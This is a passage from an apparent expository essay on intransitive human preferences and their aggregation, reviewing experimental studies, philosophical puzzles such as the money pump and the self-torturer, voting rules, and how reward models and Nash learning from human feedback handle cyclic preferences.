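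Chen and colleagues show that labels also share a weakness with revealed preferences, because people respond to things they never mention. They used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much seven qualities of AI responses mattered to them, including factuality, creativity and safety, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Features the survey had not asked about, such as length, formatting and refusal language, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text-based measures of the seven qualities.

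People who gave a quality high priority in the survey did favour responses from models that other participants perceived as strong on it. But they didn't favour responses that scored higher on the text-based measure of the same quality, so part of the mismatch may lie in how researchers measure qualities such as factuality. Specific requests were more informative than general priorities. When someone had asked for briefer answers, even in an earlier conversation, length counted for less in that person's ratings. A developer who wants to know whether annotators value long answers would do better to ask them about length than about helpfulness.

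## Do individuals have cyclic preferences, and are these mistakes?

Some people's records will contain cycles whichever kind of evidence a system collects. The nurse who said they preferred days to nights, nights to weekends and weekends to days may have ticked the wrong box, may have changed their mind between questions, or may really hold all three preferences at once. Removing the cycle would help the nurse if it came from a slip, but would overrule them if they hold all three preferences and would defend them. The system's designers therefore need to know how often people really hold cyclic preferences, and whether such preferences are mistakes even then.

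### Tversky's gamblers

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) set out to show that people produce cycles predictably under the right conditions. His main experiment used five gambles in which the prize fell a little as the chance of winning rose. In a later version with 2007 prices, the gambles ranged from a 7-in-24 chance of $28.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $22.40. The chances of winning neighbouring gambles differ by only 1 in 24, so a person may ignore that difference and take the bigger prize. The chances for the first and last gambles differ by 4 in 24, so the same person may take the likelier win. Someone who decides this way prefers each gamble to the next, but prefers the last to the first.

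Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept eight who seemed prone to cycles. They chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles in between to stop them from repeating remembered answers. People didn't always choose the same way, so Tversky counted a person as preferring whichever gamble they chose more often. He then tested for weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time. Tversky reported that some subjects failed this test. The experiment could show that some people have cyclic preferences but, because of the screening, not how common such preferences are.

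Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, doubted that it showed even that. They imagine a student who meets an adviser three times a week and each time offers her a choice between two of three places: the alumni centre, the library and the coffee shop. The adviser picks the centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the centre, each two thirds of the time. She always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building each day. Her choices therefore fail Tversky's test, even though her ranking on any one day is transitive. Her three daily rankings form the same majority cycle as the three voters' rankings in the first section.

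A different test allows for people who switch between rankings. If a person always follows some transitive ranking, though not always the same one, their choices among any three options must satisfy the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

To see why, suppose that someone has a transitive ranking on every occasion, and prefers A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. Both preferences hold on at least 80% of occasions, so the person must prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. The adviser passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is 1, the maximum allowed. Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C only 70% of the time fails, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1. The two tests give opposite results for each person, since the adviser's majority choices are cyclic and the second person's are transitive.

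When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the inequality to Tversky's eight subjects, six violated it somewhere, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and added two more sets of gambles. Each student made 818 choices, and one of the 18 significantly violated the inequality. In simulations, the test detected about 77% of randomly generated violations, so low statistical power probably doesn't explain why they found so few.

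### Gambles designed to produce cycles

Perhaps Tversky's gambles were simply not very good at producing cycles. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed new ones from a mathematical paradox. Each gamble in their strongest set has three equally likely prizes, in pounds:

- X pays 15, 15 or 3.
- Y pays 10 for certain.
- Z pays 27, 5 or 5.

If the gambles are drawn independently, X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. This rule would be sensible for, say, a fund manager whose bonus depends only on beating a rival.

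A hundred students answered questions about ten such sets, plus an eleventh for comparison, and later answered them all again. Their choices formed cycles 26.5% of the time across the ten sets, 59% of the time for the set above, and 6% of the time for the comparison set. The 59% is hard to explain without real cyclic preferences. People with one transitive ranking who make random slips produce cycles at most 25% of the time, and people who draw a new transitive ranking before every choice produce them at most about a third of the time. In 366 cases a student gave the same three answers in both rounds, and in 117 of those the answers formed a cycle. The more consistent half of the students also had more cycles than the less consistent half, whereas we would expect them to have fewer if slips had caused most of the cycles.

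The paradox didn't explain most of the cycles, though. Only 7% of all patterns ran in the direction it predicts, while about 19% ran in the opposite direction. Each student also saw each set only twice, so the experiment couldn't show whether a few people cycled consistently or many cycled occasionally.

Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, took the four sets that had produced the most cycles and asked 22 students to make each choice twice in each of 30 short sessions. He assumed that people's true preferences stay the same within a session, so if someone's two answers to a question differ, one of them is a slip. If a person slips with probability e, their two answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). A person whose answers differ 18% of the time therefore has a slip rate of 10%. Birnbaum could then estimate how often each person's true preferences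 were cyclic, while letting those preferences change between sessions.

Seven of the 22 students had cyclic preferences at least part of the time, and cycles made up about 14% of the estimated true patterns. One student's preferences were cyclic in about 95% of cases. Another student began with mostly transitive choices, moved to a cycle about two thirds of the way through, and repeated it without exception in the last eight sessions. Across all sessions, this student's choices satisfied the triangle inequality perfectly.

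Birnbaum shows why the inequality can mislead. Someone can pass it despite holding a cycle a third of the time, the reverse cycle another third, and a transitive ranking the rest of the time. A person with a fixed ranking of A over B over C can fail it if they mistakenly choose the option they rank lower 10% of the time between A and B and between B and C, and 30% of the time between A and C, which produces the same 90%, 90% and 70% as the failing case above. His own method has weaknesses too. The sample was small, the model fitted three of the 22 students poorly, and five students usually chose the plainly worse gamble in questions he had included to check attention.

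### Separating cycles from noise by timing

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses the time people take to decide to infer what they prefer. People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, and they make more errors when they are close to indifferent, so errors tend to be slow. If a person chooses A more often than B among choices made within one second, within two seconds, and so on for every time limit, the method classifies the person as really preferring A. In symbols, the condition is that P(A over B) × F_A(t) is at least P(B over A) × F_B(t) for every t, where F_A(t) is the proportion of the person's A choices made within time t, and F_B(t) is the same for B.

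The method can confirm an apparent cycle or leave it undecided. One participant's choices among three gambles formed a cycle, with majorities of 65%, 90% and 60%, and all three preferences passed the timing test. Another participant's cycle had majorities of 55%, 80% and 60%, but the last preference failed the test, so the cycle might have been noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two older experiments, with 60 and 30 participants. Of the sets of gambles for which the method could establish every preference, an average of 19% were cyclic in the first experiment and 14% in the second. The rate varied a lot between participants, and some in the second experiment had no real cycles.

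Their claim that the evidence is conclusive depends on the assumptions that stronger preferences produce faster choices and that noise doesn't favour one option on average. Many psychology experiments support the first assumption, but the second is harder to check.

An earlier reanalysis of the same 30 participants was more cautious. The original researchers had used their own index to classify 18 of them as intransitive. *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"* (Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter, 2015) compared formal models of each person's choices. Models that allow cycles did best for seven participants, and transitive models did best for 14. The comparison was inconclusive for the other nine.

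| Study | People | Gambles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regenwetter and colleagues | 18 | Tversky's and two similar sets | 1 person broke the triangle inequality significantly |
| Brown and colleagues | 30 | Similar to Tversky's | Models that allow cycles did best for 7 people; 9 undecided |
| Butler and Pogrebna | 100 | Ten sets designed to produce cycles | 26.5% of patterns cyclic, before allowing for slips |
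| Birnbaum | 22 | The four sets with the most cycles | 7 people cyclic at times; 14% of estimated true patterns |
| Alós-Ferrer and colleagues | 60 and 30 | Gambles with a single prize | 19% and 14% of testable sets cyclic |

These figures measure different things, so averaging them would make little sense, but Birnbaum's method and the timing method give similar estimates despite resting on different assumptions. For gambles that researchers picked to bring cycles out, it seems reasonable to estimate that 10–20% of patterns are real cycles, and that perhaps a quarter to a third of people have a real cycle at some point. Very few people are cyclic most of the time. The rate for ordinary choices is probably lower, because even the 6% in Butler and Pogrebna's comparison set includes slips. All these experiments used gambles, so the rate for choices between shifts, wards or chatbot answers could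 be quite different.

### The money pump

A real cycle might still be irrational. The best-known argument that it is irrational is the money pump, which goes back to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. Suppose the nurse works weekends. A colleague offers to swap for nights if the nurse pays £1, and the nurse accepts, because they prefer nights to weekends. The colleague then offers days for another £1, and the nurse accepts again. The colleague then offers weekends for £1, and the nurse, who prefers weekends to days, pays a third time. The nurse is back on weekends, £3 poorer, and would accept the first offer again.

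The decision theorist Peter Fishburn, who developed a version of utility theory that allows cycles, replied that sensible people would not let this happen. The nurse would notice after a swap or two and stop trading. On this view, preferring nights to weekends doesn't commit anyone to accepting every offer to swap weekends for nights in a series of trades.

Philosophers including Wlodek Rabinowicz and Johan Gustafsson have answered with money pumps that work even on people who look ahead. In one, the nurse works days and knows that the colleague will make up to three offers, stopping as soon as the nurse accepts one. The first is to pay £1 and stay on days, the second is to move to nights, and the third is to move to weekends. If the nurse refuses all three, they stay on days for free. A nurse who looks ahead reasons backwards from the last offer. At the third offer they would take weekends,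 which they prefer to days. At the second they would take nights, which they prefer to the weekends they would get by refusing. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to nights. The nurse prefers days to nights even at a cost of £1, so they accept the first offer and pay to stay on a shift they could have kept for free.

The nurse could avoid the pump by resolving in advance to refuse every offer, if they could trust themselves to settle for the job they like less when the third offer came. That seems a fair reply, but it means acting against one of the three preferences. The pump shows that cyclic preferences can leave a person worse off when somebody sets out to exploit them. It doesn't show which of the three preferences is wrong, or that the nurse should give one up when nobody is exploiting them.

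A hospital system could also create a pump by accident. If it acted on each of the nurse's preferences whenever a swap became possible, it would keep moving the nurse through the three shifts, and each move would disrupt the nurse's life a little. Its designers can prevent this by limiting swaps, without changing what the nurse wants.

### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn's 1990 puzzle of the self-torturer makes a cycle look reasonable. A man wears a device that gives him an electric current, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. The steps are so small that he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may stay where he is, or move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never go back down. Each step seems worth taking, since he gets $10,000 and feels no worse. But at the highest settings he is in such agony that he would gladly return all the money to be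 back at 0. So he prefers each setting to the one below it, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000.

Quinn thought the man's preferences were understandable and the mistake would be to follow them one step at a time. Quinn advised choosing a reasonable stopping point in advance and keeping to it, even though the man will want to go one step further when he reaches it.

Others have looked for the mistake in the individual steps. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy argued that two settings can feel the same side by side and still differ in how painful they are. Taking every step pays $10 million. If avoiding the agony at the end is worth more than that, and the harms of the steps add up, the average step must do more than $10,000 worth of harm. At least one of the man's preferences is then mistaken, even if he can't tell which. Someone who doubts that harms add up in this way can reject the conclusion.

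Laboratory results resemble this puzzle. In both of the experiments that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalysed, the most frequent real cycles came from series of small trade-offs. People accepted slightly smaller prizes for slightly better chances several times, then returned to the original large prize, even though the chance of winning it was much lower. Smokers, dieters and people who put off a check-up by one more week could easily produce the same pattern. A system that learned only from single steps would keep helping such people take the next one, so a value-learning system should also ask them where they want to end up.

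### Is "better than" itself transitive?

The arguments so far assume that one outcome can't be better than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin deny this. A typical example of theirs begins with a year of excruciating pain. Two years of slightly milder pain would be worse, and four years of pain slightly milder still would be worse again. After enough steps, the series reaches an immensely long mild headache. Each stage is worse than the one before, yet most people judge the year of agony to be worse than the headache, however long it lasts.

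Temkin's explanation is that different considerations matter in different comparisons. Duration matters a great deal when two pains are similar in intensity, but hardly at all when one is agony and the other a mild headache. If the value of an outcome depends on what it is compared with, the comparisons need not be transitive. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) reaches a related conclusion, that rationality requires preferences to be transitive only in some cases.

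John Broome disagrees, holding that transitivity is part of what comparative words mean. If one person is taller than a second, and the second is taller than a third, anyone who denies that the first is taller than the third has misunderstood "taller", and "better" works the same way. On this view, at least one of the judgements in the pain example must be false. Broome suspects the judgement about the headache, because people are bad at imagining very large numbers, such as millions of years.

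His suspicion is reasonable, since nobody has experienced a million-year headache. But even if Broome is right about the word "better", the considerations that people weigh may still change from one comparison to another, and a system that learns from those comparisons will still find cycles. The self-torturer case also doesn't depend on immense lengths of time, since a thousand weeks is about 19 years.

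Broome removes some cycles in another way, by describing the options more fully. His example is Maurice, who chooses Rome over a mountaineering trip because mountains frighten him, and home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. Given a choice between home and the mountains, he goes to the mountains, because staying at home would be cowardly. Staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different option from staying at home after turning down Rome, so Maurice has four options and no cycle. But enough detail can explain away any cycle, so Broome counts two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A system that followed this rule would need someone to decide which differences qualify, which is another of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said behaviour can't supply.

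Veit (2024) argues in *What to make of intransitive preferences?* that the search for one true theory of rationality is misguided, and that whether a model should assume transitivity depends on its purpose. This is useful to designers because a system that only has to predict the nurse's choices can keep the cycle in its model, but one that has to set next month's rota must pick a shift.

### Asking people about their own cycles

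Researchers can also ask people whether they think their own cycles are mistakes. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck did this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They showed people abstract rules such as transitivity, asked which they wanted to follow, and then had them choose between lotteries. When people's choices broke a rule they had endorsed, the researchers pointed this out and let them change the choices, the endorsement or both. Between 82% and 90% of people endorsed the standard rules. Nearly four times as many changed their choices to fit a rule as withdrew their endorsement, which suggests that most violations were mistakes.

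Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, list several objections to this design. It mixed the standard rules with nonsensical ones, which may have made the standard ones look good. It called them "decision rules" and told people that their choices were inconsistent with them, which suggests that the choices were wrong. It didn't mention any reasons someone might want to break a rule. And it offered revisions only to people who had endorsed a rule and then broken it, which left out anyone who had rejected the rule from the start.

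One reason to break transitivity is regret. In this example, adapted from an experiment in the 1990s, a single draw decides what all three gambles pay:

| Gamble | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Middle | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Safe | €9 | €9 | €9 |

A person may choose the safe option over the middle one because they would hate to get €3 when they could have had €9. They may choose the middle option over the risky one to avoid getting €5 instead of €14. But they may also choose the risky option over the safe one to avoid getting €9 instead of €24. These choices form a cycle, which can arise, for example, in someone who values each extra euro less than the last and minds one large regret more than several small ones. In the original experiment, 21 of 100 people chose in exactly this cycle.

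Herweg and colleagues changed the design to meet the objections. They used only plausible rules, called them "choice assistants", and let everyone review all their choices, whether or not they had broken a rule. People endorsed a rule by letting it determine a later choice, with real money at stake. Of the 237 people in the main experiment, 68% endorsed transitivity and 28% broke it at least once. Those who endorsed it broke it about as often as those who didn't.

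After the revisions, 30 people still had a cycle and rejected transitivity, while 11 had removed their cycles and endorsed it. So of the 41 people whose violations the researchers could classify clearly, 73% had violated transitivity intentionally. Another 29 people fitted neither description, and the remaining 167 never violated transitivity. When the researchers counted only people who had endorsed transitivity at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the intentional share fell to a little under half. Much of the disagreement between the two studies therefore comes from which people they count.

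The new design may instead overstate how many violations are intentional. The researchers chose gambles that give people a reason to break the rules, although 83% of clear violations of transitivity were still classed as intentional when another 112 people saw a plainer display that hid how the prizes lined up. A bigger problem is that someone who thinks transitivity is sensible may still not want a "choice assistant" to choose for them, and would then look like someone who rejects the rule. Some people may also have been too tired to change anything at the end of a 90-minute session. However, in 29% of the violations classed as intentional, across all the rules tested, the person had changed their mind about whether to endorse the rule, which takes some effort.

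Together, the two studies show that when people see their cycles, some correct them and others keep them, and that the presentation can affect which they do. Neither study gives a rate of mistakes that a designer could safely build into a system.

### When should a system correct someone?

A system should assume very little from seeing a cycle once. Suppose a person has a transitive ranking of three options and slips on each pair 10% of the time. The chance that their three answers form a cycle is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 plus 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. Slips alone would therefore produce nearly as many cycles as the lower estimates of the real rate. If the system asks all three questions again and the slips are independent, the chance of getting the same false cycle twice is below 1%. Repeating a few questions takes little effort and catches most slips without anyone having to decide what is rational.

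If the cycle comes back, the system can show the person their three answers and ask whether they would like to change any. It should avoid saying "your answers are inconsistent," because that invites a correction. The system should also ask some people whose answers were consistent, as Herweg and colleagues did, so that being asked doesn't imply a mistake. For a series of small steps like the self-torturer's, it would help to show the end of the series as well as the next step.

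Some people will still keep their cyclic preferences, as 30 of the 237 people in the Bonn experiment did. The system may have good reasons to act on only part of such a preference, since the nurse can work only one shift at a time. But it would then be choosing for the nurse, and it should record the choice as its own instead of storing a ranking with the cycle removed as if the nurse had given it. Keeping the original answers also lets designers use an aggregation rule that accepts cyclic preferences.

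## How can cyclic preferences be combined?

Suppose the nurse reviews their three answers about shifts and keeps the cycle. The hospital still has to draw up a rota for the whole ward. An aggregation rule that uses only pairwise comparisons can take the nurse's answers as they are, because its only input for each pair is how many people prefer each option.

Such a rule treats a cycle the same way wherever it came from. Suppose the nurse has two colleagues, one who ranks days first, nights second and weekends third, and another who ranks them in the reverse order. The colleagues cancel each other out, so each of the nurse's three preferences wins by two votes to one. In the first section, three consistent people produced a cycle with the same counts. A method that handles majority cycles will therefore also handle cycles within a person, once the system has pooled everyone's comparisons. A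 system that checks whether the nurse's cycle was a mistake has to do so before pooling.

The same ambiguity can arise with a single chooser. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examined language models' choices between pairs of options. Random noise around a single ranking couldn't explain the inconsistencies in any of the models or datasets it covered, and a mixture of several rankings predicted the choices better. A chooser who seems inconsistent may be switching between several consistent rankings, like the adviser whose favourite meeting place depended on where she had just taught.

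### One hundred delegates and four budgets

Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, give an example in which 100 delegates must divide a nation's tax revenue between education, transport, health and the military. Four parties have each proposed a budget, and the delegates rank the proposals like this:

| Delegates | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
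| 25 | A | B | C | D |
| 20 | B | A | C | D |
| 45 | C | A | D | B |
| 10 | D | B | C | A |

The majority margin of A over B is the number of delegates who prefer A (25 + 45 = 70) minus the number who prefer B (20 + 10 = 30), so A beats B by 40. B beats C by 10 and C beats A by 10, which completes a majority cycle. D beats B by 10 but loses to A and C by 80 each. Every budget loses to at least one other, so a majority would vote to replace whichever one the delegates adopt.

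A designer can rank the budgets, which overrides at least one majority, or keep the cycle and choose a mix of budgets.

### Forcing an order

John Kemeny's 1959 rule picks the ranking that disagrees least with people's preferences. To measure disagreement, it takes each pair of options, counts the delegates who prefer the one ranked lower, and adds up the counts. The ranking C, A, D, B has 195 disagreements out of a possible 600, the fewest of all 24 rankings. It is also the only ranking that contradicts just one majority, the 55 delegates who prefer B to C.

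Peyton Young worked out a statistical justification for Kemeny's rule in the 1980s. If a correct ranking exists, and people judge each pair independently with the same better-than-even chance of being right, then Kemeny's ranking is the one most likely to be correct. This is a good reason to use the rule when people are estimating something, such as which of several answers contains the fewest errors, but a much weaker one when delegates want different things. The rule is also hard to compute. Twenty responses can be ranked in about 2.4 billion billion ways, and the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

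*Voting with the Graph* (2025) makes similar assumptions about labels from AI judges instead of people. It treats cycles as a sign of unreliable judgements and filters them out. Its guarantees require that a true ranking exists and that most cycles come from random error. It concedes that some cycles may be genuine, for instance when one response is more accurate and another more creative.

Nicolaus Tideman's ranked pairs rule goes through the majority results from the largest margin to the smallest and keeps each one unless it would form a cycle with those already kept. For the delegates, it keeps A over D and C over D (margins of 80), then A over B (40). The other three results all have a margin of 10, so a tie-break decides whether A or C wins. If B over C comes next, the rule rejects the other two results, and the ranking is A, B, C, D. If either of the others comes next, the ranking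 is C, A, D, B.

Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs both return a ranking without showing how much people disagreed. HodgeRank, which Xiaoye Jiang, Lek-Heng Lim, Yuan Yao and Yinyu Ye published in 2011, shows this by splitting the margins into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic remainder. When people have compared every pair equally often, each option's score is the sum of its margins divided by the number of options. For A, this is (40 − 10 + 80)/4 = 27.5. C gets 20, B gets −10 and D gets −37.5.

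| Result | Margin | Difference in scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 40 | 37.5 | 2.5 |
| B over C | 10 | −30 | 40 |
| C over A | 10 | −7.5 | 17.5 |
| A over D | 80 | 65 | 15 |
| C over D | 80 | 57.5 | 22.5 |
| D over B | 10 | −27.5 | 37.5 |

The remainder is purely cyclic, because each option's gains and losses in it cancel out. B, for example, gains 40 against C but loses 2.5 against A and 37.5 against D. The squares of the margins add up to 14,700 and the squares of the remainders to 4,050, so about 28% of the pattern is cyclic. The scores rank the budgets A, C, B, D. A designer might accept such a ranking if the remainder were 2%, but at 28% the ranking probably leaves out something important.

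Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, apply a similar split to reward models. They convert the share p of people who prefer one response to another into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If scores fully explained the preferences, the log-odds around any cycle would add up to zero. For the delegates' cycle, the sum is about 0.85 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 1.25. Dong and colleagues prove, under a mild condition, that such sums set a minimum on a reward model's error, whatever scores it learns.

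A more detailed representation of the responses can expose more cycles. A model that can't distinguish B from C must give them the same score, which is an error but keeps the cycle from appearing. In experiments with joke ratings and sushi rankings, more detail reduced the error from confusing different items but increased the error from cycles. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

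*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) divides the preference model into one component for general quality and another for cycles. The researchers tested the model on cyclic data they had constructed, so the results show that such a model can represent cycles, but not whether human feedback contains many.

### Why reward models rank by Borda score

An option's Borda score is its average win rate against the other options. Budget A wins 70% of the delegates against B, 45% against C and 90% against D, an average of 68%. C averages 63%, B 43% and D 25%, so the order is A, C, B, D, the same as HodgeRank's.

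Standard reward models also produce this order. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), and Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, which they trace to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work. The short proof assumes that every pair appears equally often in the data and that the model can give each option any score.

A Bradley–Terry model with scores r predicts that a share σ(r(A) − r(B)) of people prefer A to B, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Training adjusts the scores until no small change would improve the fit. In the derivative of the training loss with respect to r(A), each comparison between A and another option contributes the predicted share minus the actual share. These contributions add up to zero at the best fit, so A's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, which is its Borda score. The same is true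 of every other option.

We still need to show that options with higher Borda scores get higher rewards. Let f(t) be the average predicted win rate of an option with reward t against the whole list, counting an option as winning half the time against itself. Raising t raises every term in this average, so f increases with t. Each option's Borda score, with the same half-win included, equals f of its reward, so Borda scores and rewards rank the options in the same order.

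For the delegates, the best-fitting scores are about 0.61 for A, 0.44 for C, −0.21 for B and −0.85 for D. The model therefore predicts that 54% of delegates prefer A to C, but 45% do. It also predicts that 34% prefer B to C, but 55% do. A language model trained hard to get high scores would always answer A, although a majority prefers C to A.

That may not be a bad outcome. Ninety delegates rank A first or second, and 55 rank C third. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable options, and they report the classic complaint that this can reward blandness. Many people would think A a sensible compromise, but developers adopt it by default when they choose a loss function. The result also depends on which options are listed. If B's party withdrew its proposal, C would overtake A, even though B came third. And if developers replaced each comparison with its majority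 label, as many do, A and C would tie with two wins each.

The theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's answers but isn't part of the model's input. Examples include who the annotator is, which criterion they applied, or a momentary lapse of judgement. The Borda rule therefore combines one person's inconsistent answers the same way it combines different people's answers.

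They also propose retaining some information about the conflict by training the model to predict a range of scores for each response instead of one number. In a dataset where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, this method detected that the two criteria conflicted. Penalising responses with a wide range of scores made the preference model much less likely to favour answers to "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a chatbot into doing something harmful.

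### Which guarantees survive training

A rule satisfies unanimity, also known as Pareto optimality, if it ranks A above B whenever everyone prefers A to B. The Borda rule satisfies unanimity, so an unrestricted reward model does too.

The Borda rule doesn't guarantee majority consistency, which requires a rule to return the majority ranking whenever majority preferences form a complete ranking with no cycles. Suppose three people rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. But B gets 7 Borda points and A gets 6, so a reward model would put B first. Using majority labels would fix this, because A would win both its contests, but the labels wouldn't record whether a majority was 51% or 99%.

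Real reward models can't score each response independently. They use the same parameters to compute every score from the response's features, so changing one score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that this can violate even unanimity when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, so a response that everyone prefers to another may not get the higher score.

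Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain why in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, using a case with only one person. In a numerical version of that case, three responses have two features each: a is (1, 0), b is (0, 0) and c is (−0.01, 0.01). The person scores each response as half the first feature plus the second, so they prefer a (0.5) to c (0.005), and c to b (0). Suppose the squares of the reward model's two weights must add up to 1. The model then fits the data best by putting nearly all its weight on the first feature, because this clearly separates a from both b and c. But this gives c a score of about −0.01, below b's score of 0, even though the only person in the data prefers c to b. When several people disagree, their disagreement can limit the weights in a similar way, even if no one imposes a limit.

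Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both unanimity and majority consistency can still fail with a more flexible model, in which the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. Unanimity can also fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest thinking of the voters as principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, instead of people. A failure of unanimity then means that a response can get a higher reward than another that is both more helpful and less toxic.

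Changing the data can restore unanimity when rewards are weighted sums of features. Hollender and Kraiczy show this for an idealised setting in which the differences between paired responses are spread evenly in all directions and are all the same size. Majority consistency can fail even then. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* guarantees both properties by replacing standard training with an adapted voting rule that chooses the ranking. The proofs show that failures are possible but not how often they happen in deployed models, so developers should test for them. A cheap test would be to collect pairs on which all annotators agree, keep them out of training, and count how many the reward model ranks the wrong way round.

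### Keeping the cycle and choosing a mix

All the methods so far look for a ranking. Brandl and Brandt instead allow mixes of options. A mix might assign probabilities to the four budgets or divide the money or time among them.

To describe preferences over mixes without assuming transitivity, they use a theory that Peter Fishburn developed in the 1980s, called skew-symmetric bilinear utility. Ordinary utility gives each option a number. Fishburn's theory gives each pair of options a number, φ(a, b), which is positive if the person prefers a to b and negative if they prefer b to a. "Skew-symmetric" means that reversing the pair reverses the sign, so φ(b, a) = −φ(a, b). "Bilinear" means that to compare two mixes, one takes the average of φ over every combination of an option from the first mix and an option from the second, weighted by their probabilities:

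φ(p, q) = Σ p(a) q(b) φ(a, b)

Ordinary expected utility is the special case in which φ(a, b) is u(a) − u(b), the difference between the utilities of a and b. Without that restriction, preferences can violate both transitivity and the independence axiom. For example, the nurse can have φ(days, nights) = 1, φ(nights, weekends) = 1 and φ(weekends, days) = 1.

Under the theory, the hospital should give this nurse a rota with equal shares of all three shifts. That rota scores zero against days because nights lose to days, weekends beat days, and the two cancel out. The same is true against nights and weekends, so the nurse doesn't prefer any single shift to the mixed rota. This is Brandl and Brandt's reply to the money pump, which works by offering one pure option at a time. A person who already has their best mix has no reason to pay for a swap.

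Arrow proved that no rule meets all of his conditions. Brandl and Brandt keep his requirements of unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, apply them to mixes, and strengthen "no dictator" to the condition that everyone counts equally. They drop the requirement that collective preferences be transitive. Given some technical conditions and at least five possible options, they prove that the only rule that meets their requirements is to add up everyone's φ. They also prove that this rule meets them only if each person's φ is always 1, 0 or −1. A person with such a φ prefers one mix to another when the first is more likely than the second to produce the option they like better.

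When each φ is 1, 0 or −1, adding them up gives the majority margins. To compare two mixes, the rule in effect draws an option from each and asks a randomly chosen person which they prefer. The collective preferences among A, B and C are still cyclic, but there is always at least one mix that no other mix beats. For the delegates it is 1/6 A, 1/6 B and 2/3 C, as we can check against each budget in turn:

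- Against A, B loses by 40 and C wins by 10, so the average margin is −40/6 + 20/3 = 0.
- Against B, A wins by 40 and C loses by 10, which gives 40/6 − 20/3 = 0.
- Against C, A loses by 10 and B wins by 10, which gives −10/6 + 10/6 = 0.
- Against D, A and C win by 80 each and B loses by 10, which gives 80/6 − 10/6 + 160/3 = 65.

The margin against any other mix is an average of these four numbers, so it can't be negative. In a cycle of three, each option's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. C gets the largest share because A beats B by 40, and B is the only budget that beats C.

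Since money is divisible, the delegates can combine the proposals in these proportions instead of drawing lots. This gives 25% to education, 26.7% to transport, 30% to health and 18.3% to the military.

### Training a model to give the mix

Social choice theorists call such a mix a maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras described the idea in 1965, and Fishburn later developed it. If one option beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty. Otherwise, it spreads the probability over several options. One can also think of it as the best strategy in a game where two players each pick an option and the player whose option more people prefer wins, like rock-paper-scissors.

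Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, uses this game to train a language model. It uses a preference model, which compares two responses and predicts how many people would prefer the first, instead of a reward model, which scores single responses. The language model is then trained against versions of itself to produce responses that people would prefer to its opponent's. A policy that always answered A would lose to one that always answered C, which would lose to B, which would lose to A. For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, the only stable result is the maximal lottery. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so the result only approximates the maximal lottery.

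*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) tested a method of this type on a simulated population whose majority preferences among three colours formed a cycle. The trained model named each colour about 33% of the time.

Despite this result, Nash learning can ignore large minorities. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that when there are no ties and the penalty is left out, Nash learning mixes responses only if no response beats every other in a majority vote. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote. Nash learning then always gives the fourth response, although nearly half of the people prefer the other response in each comparison.

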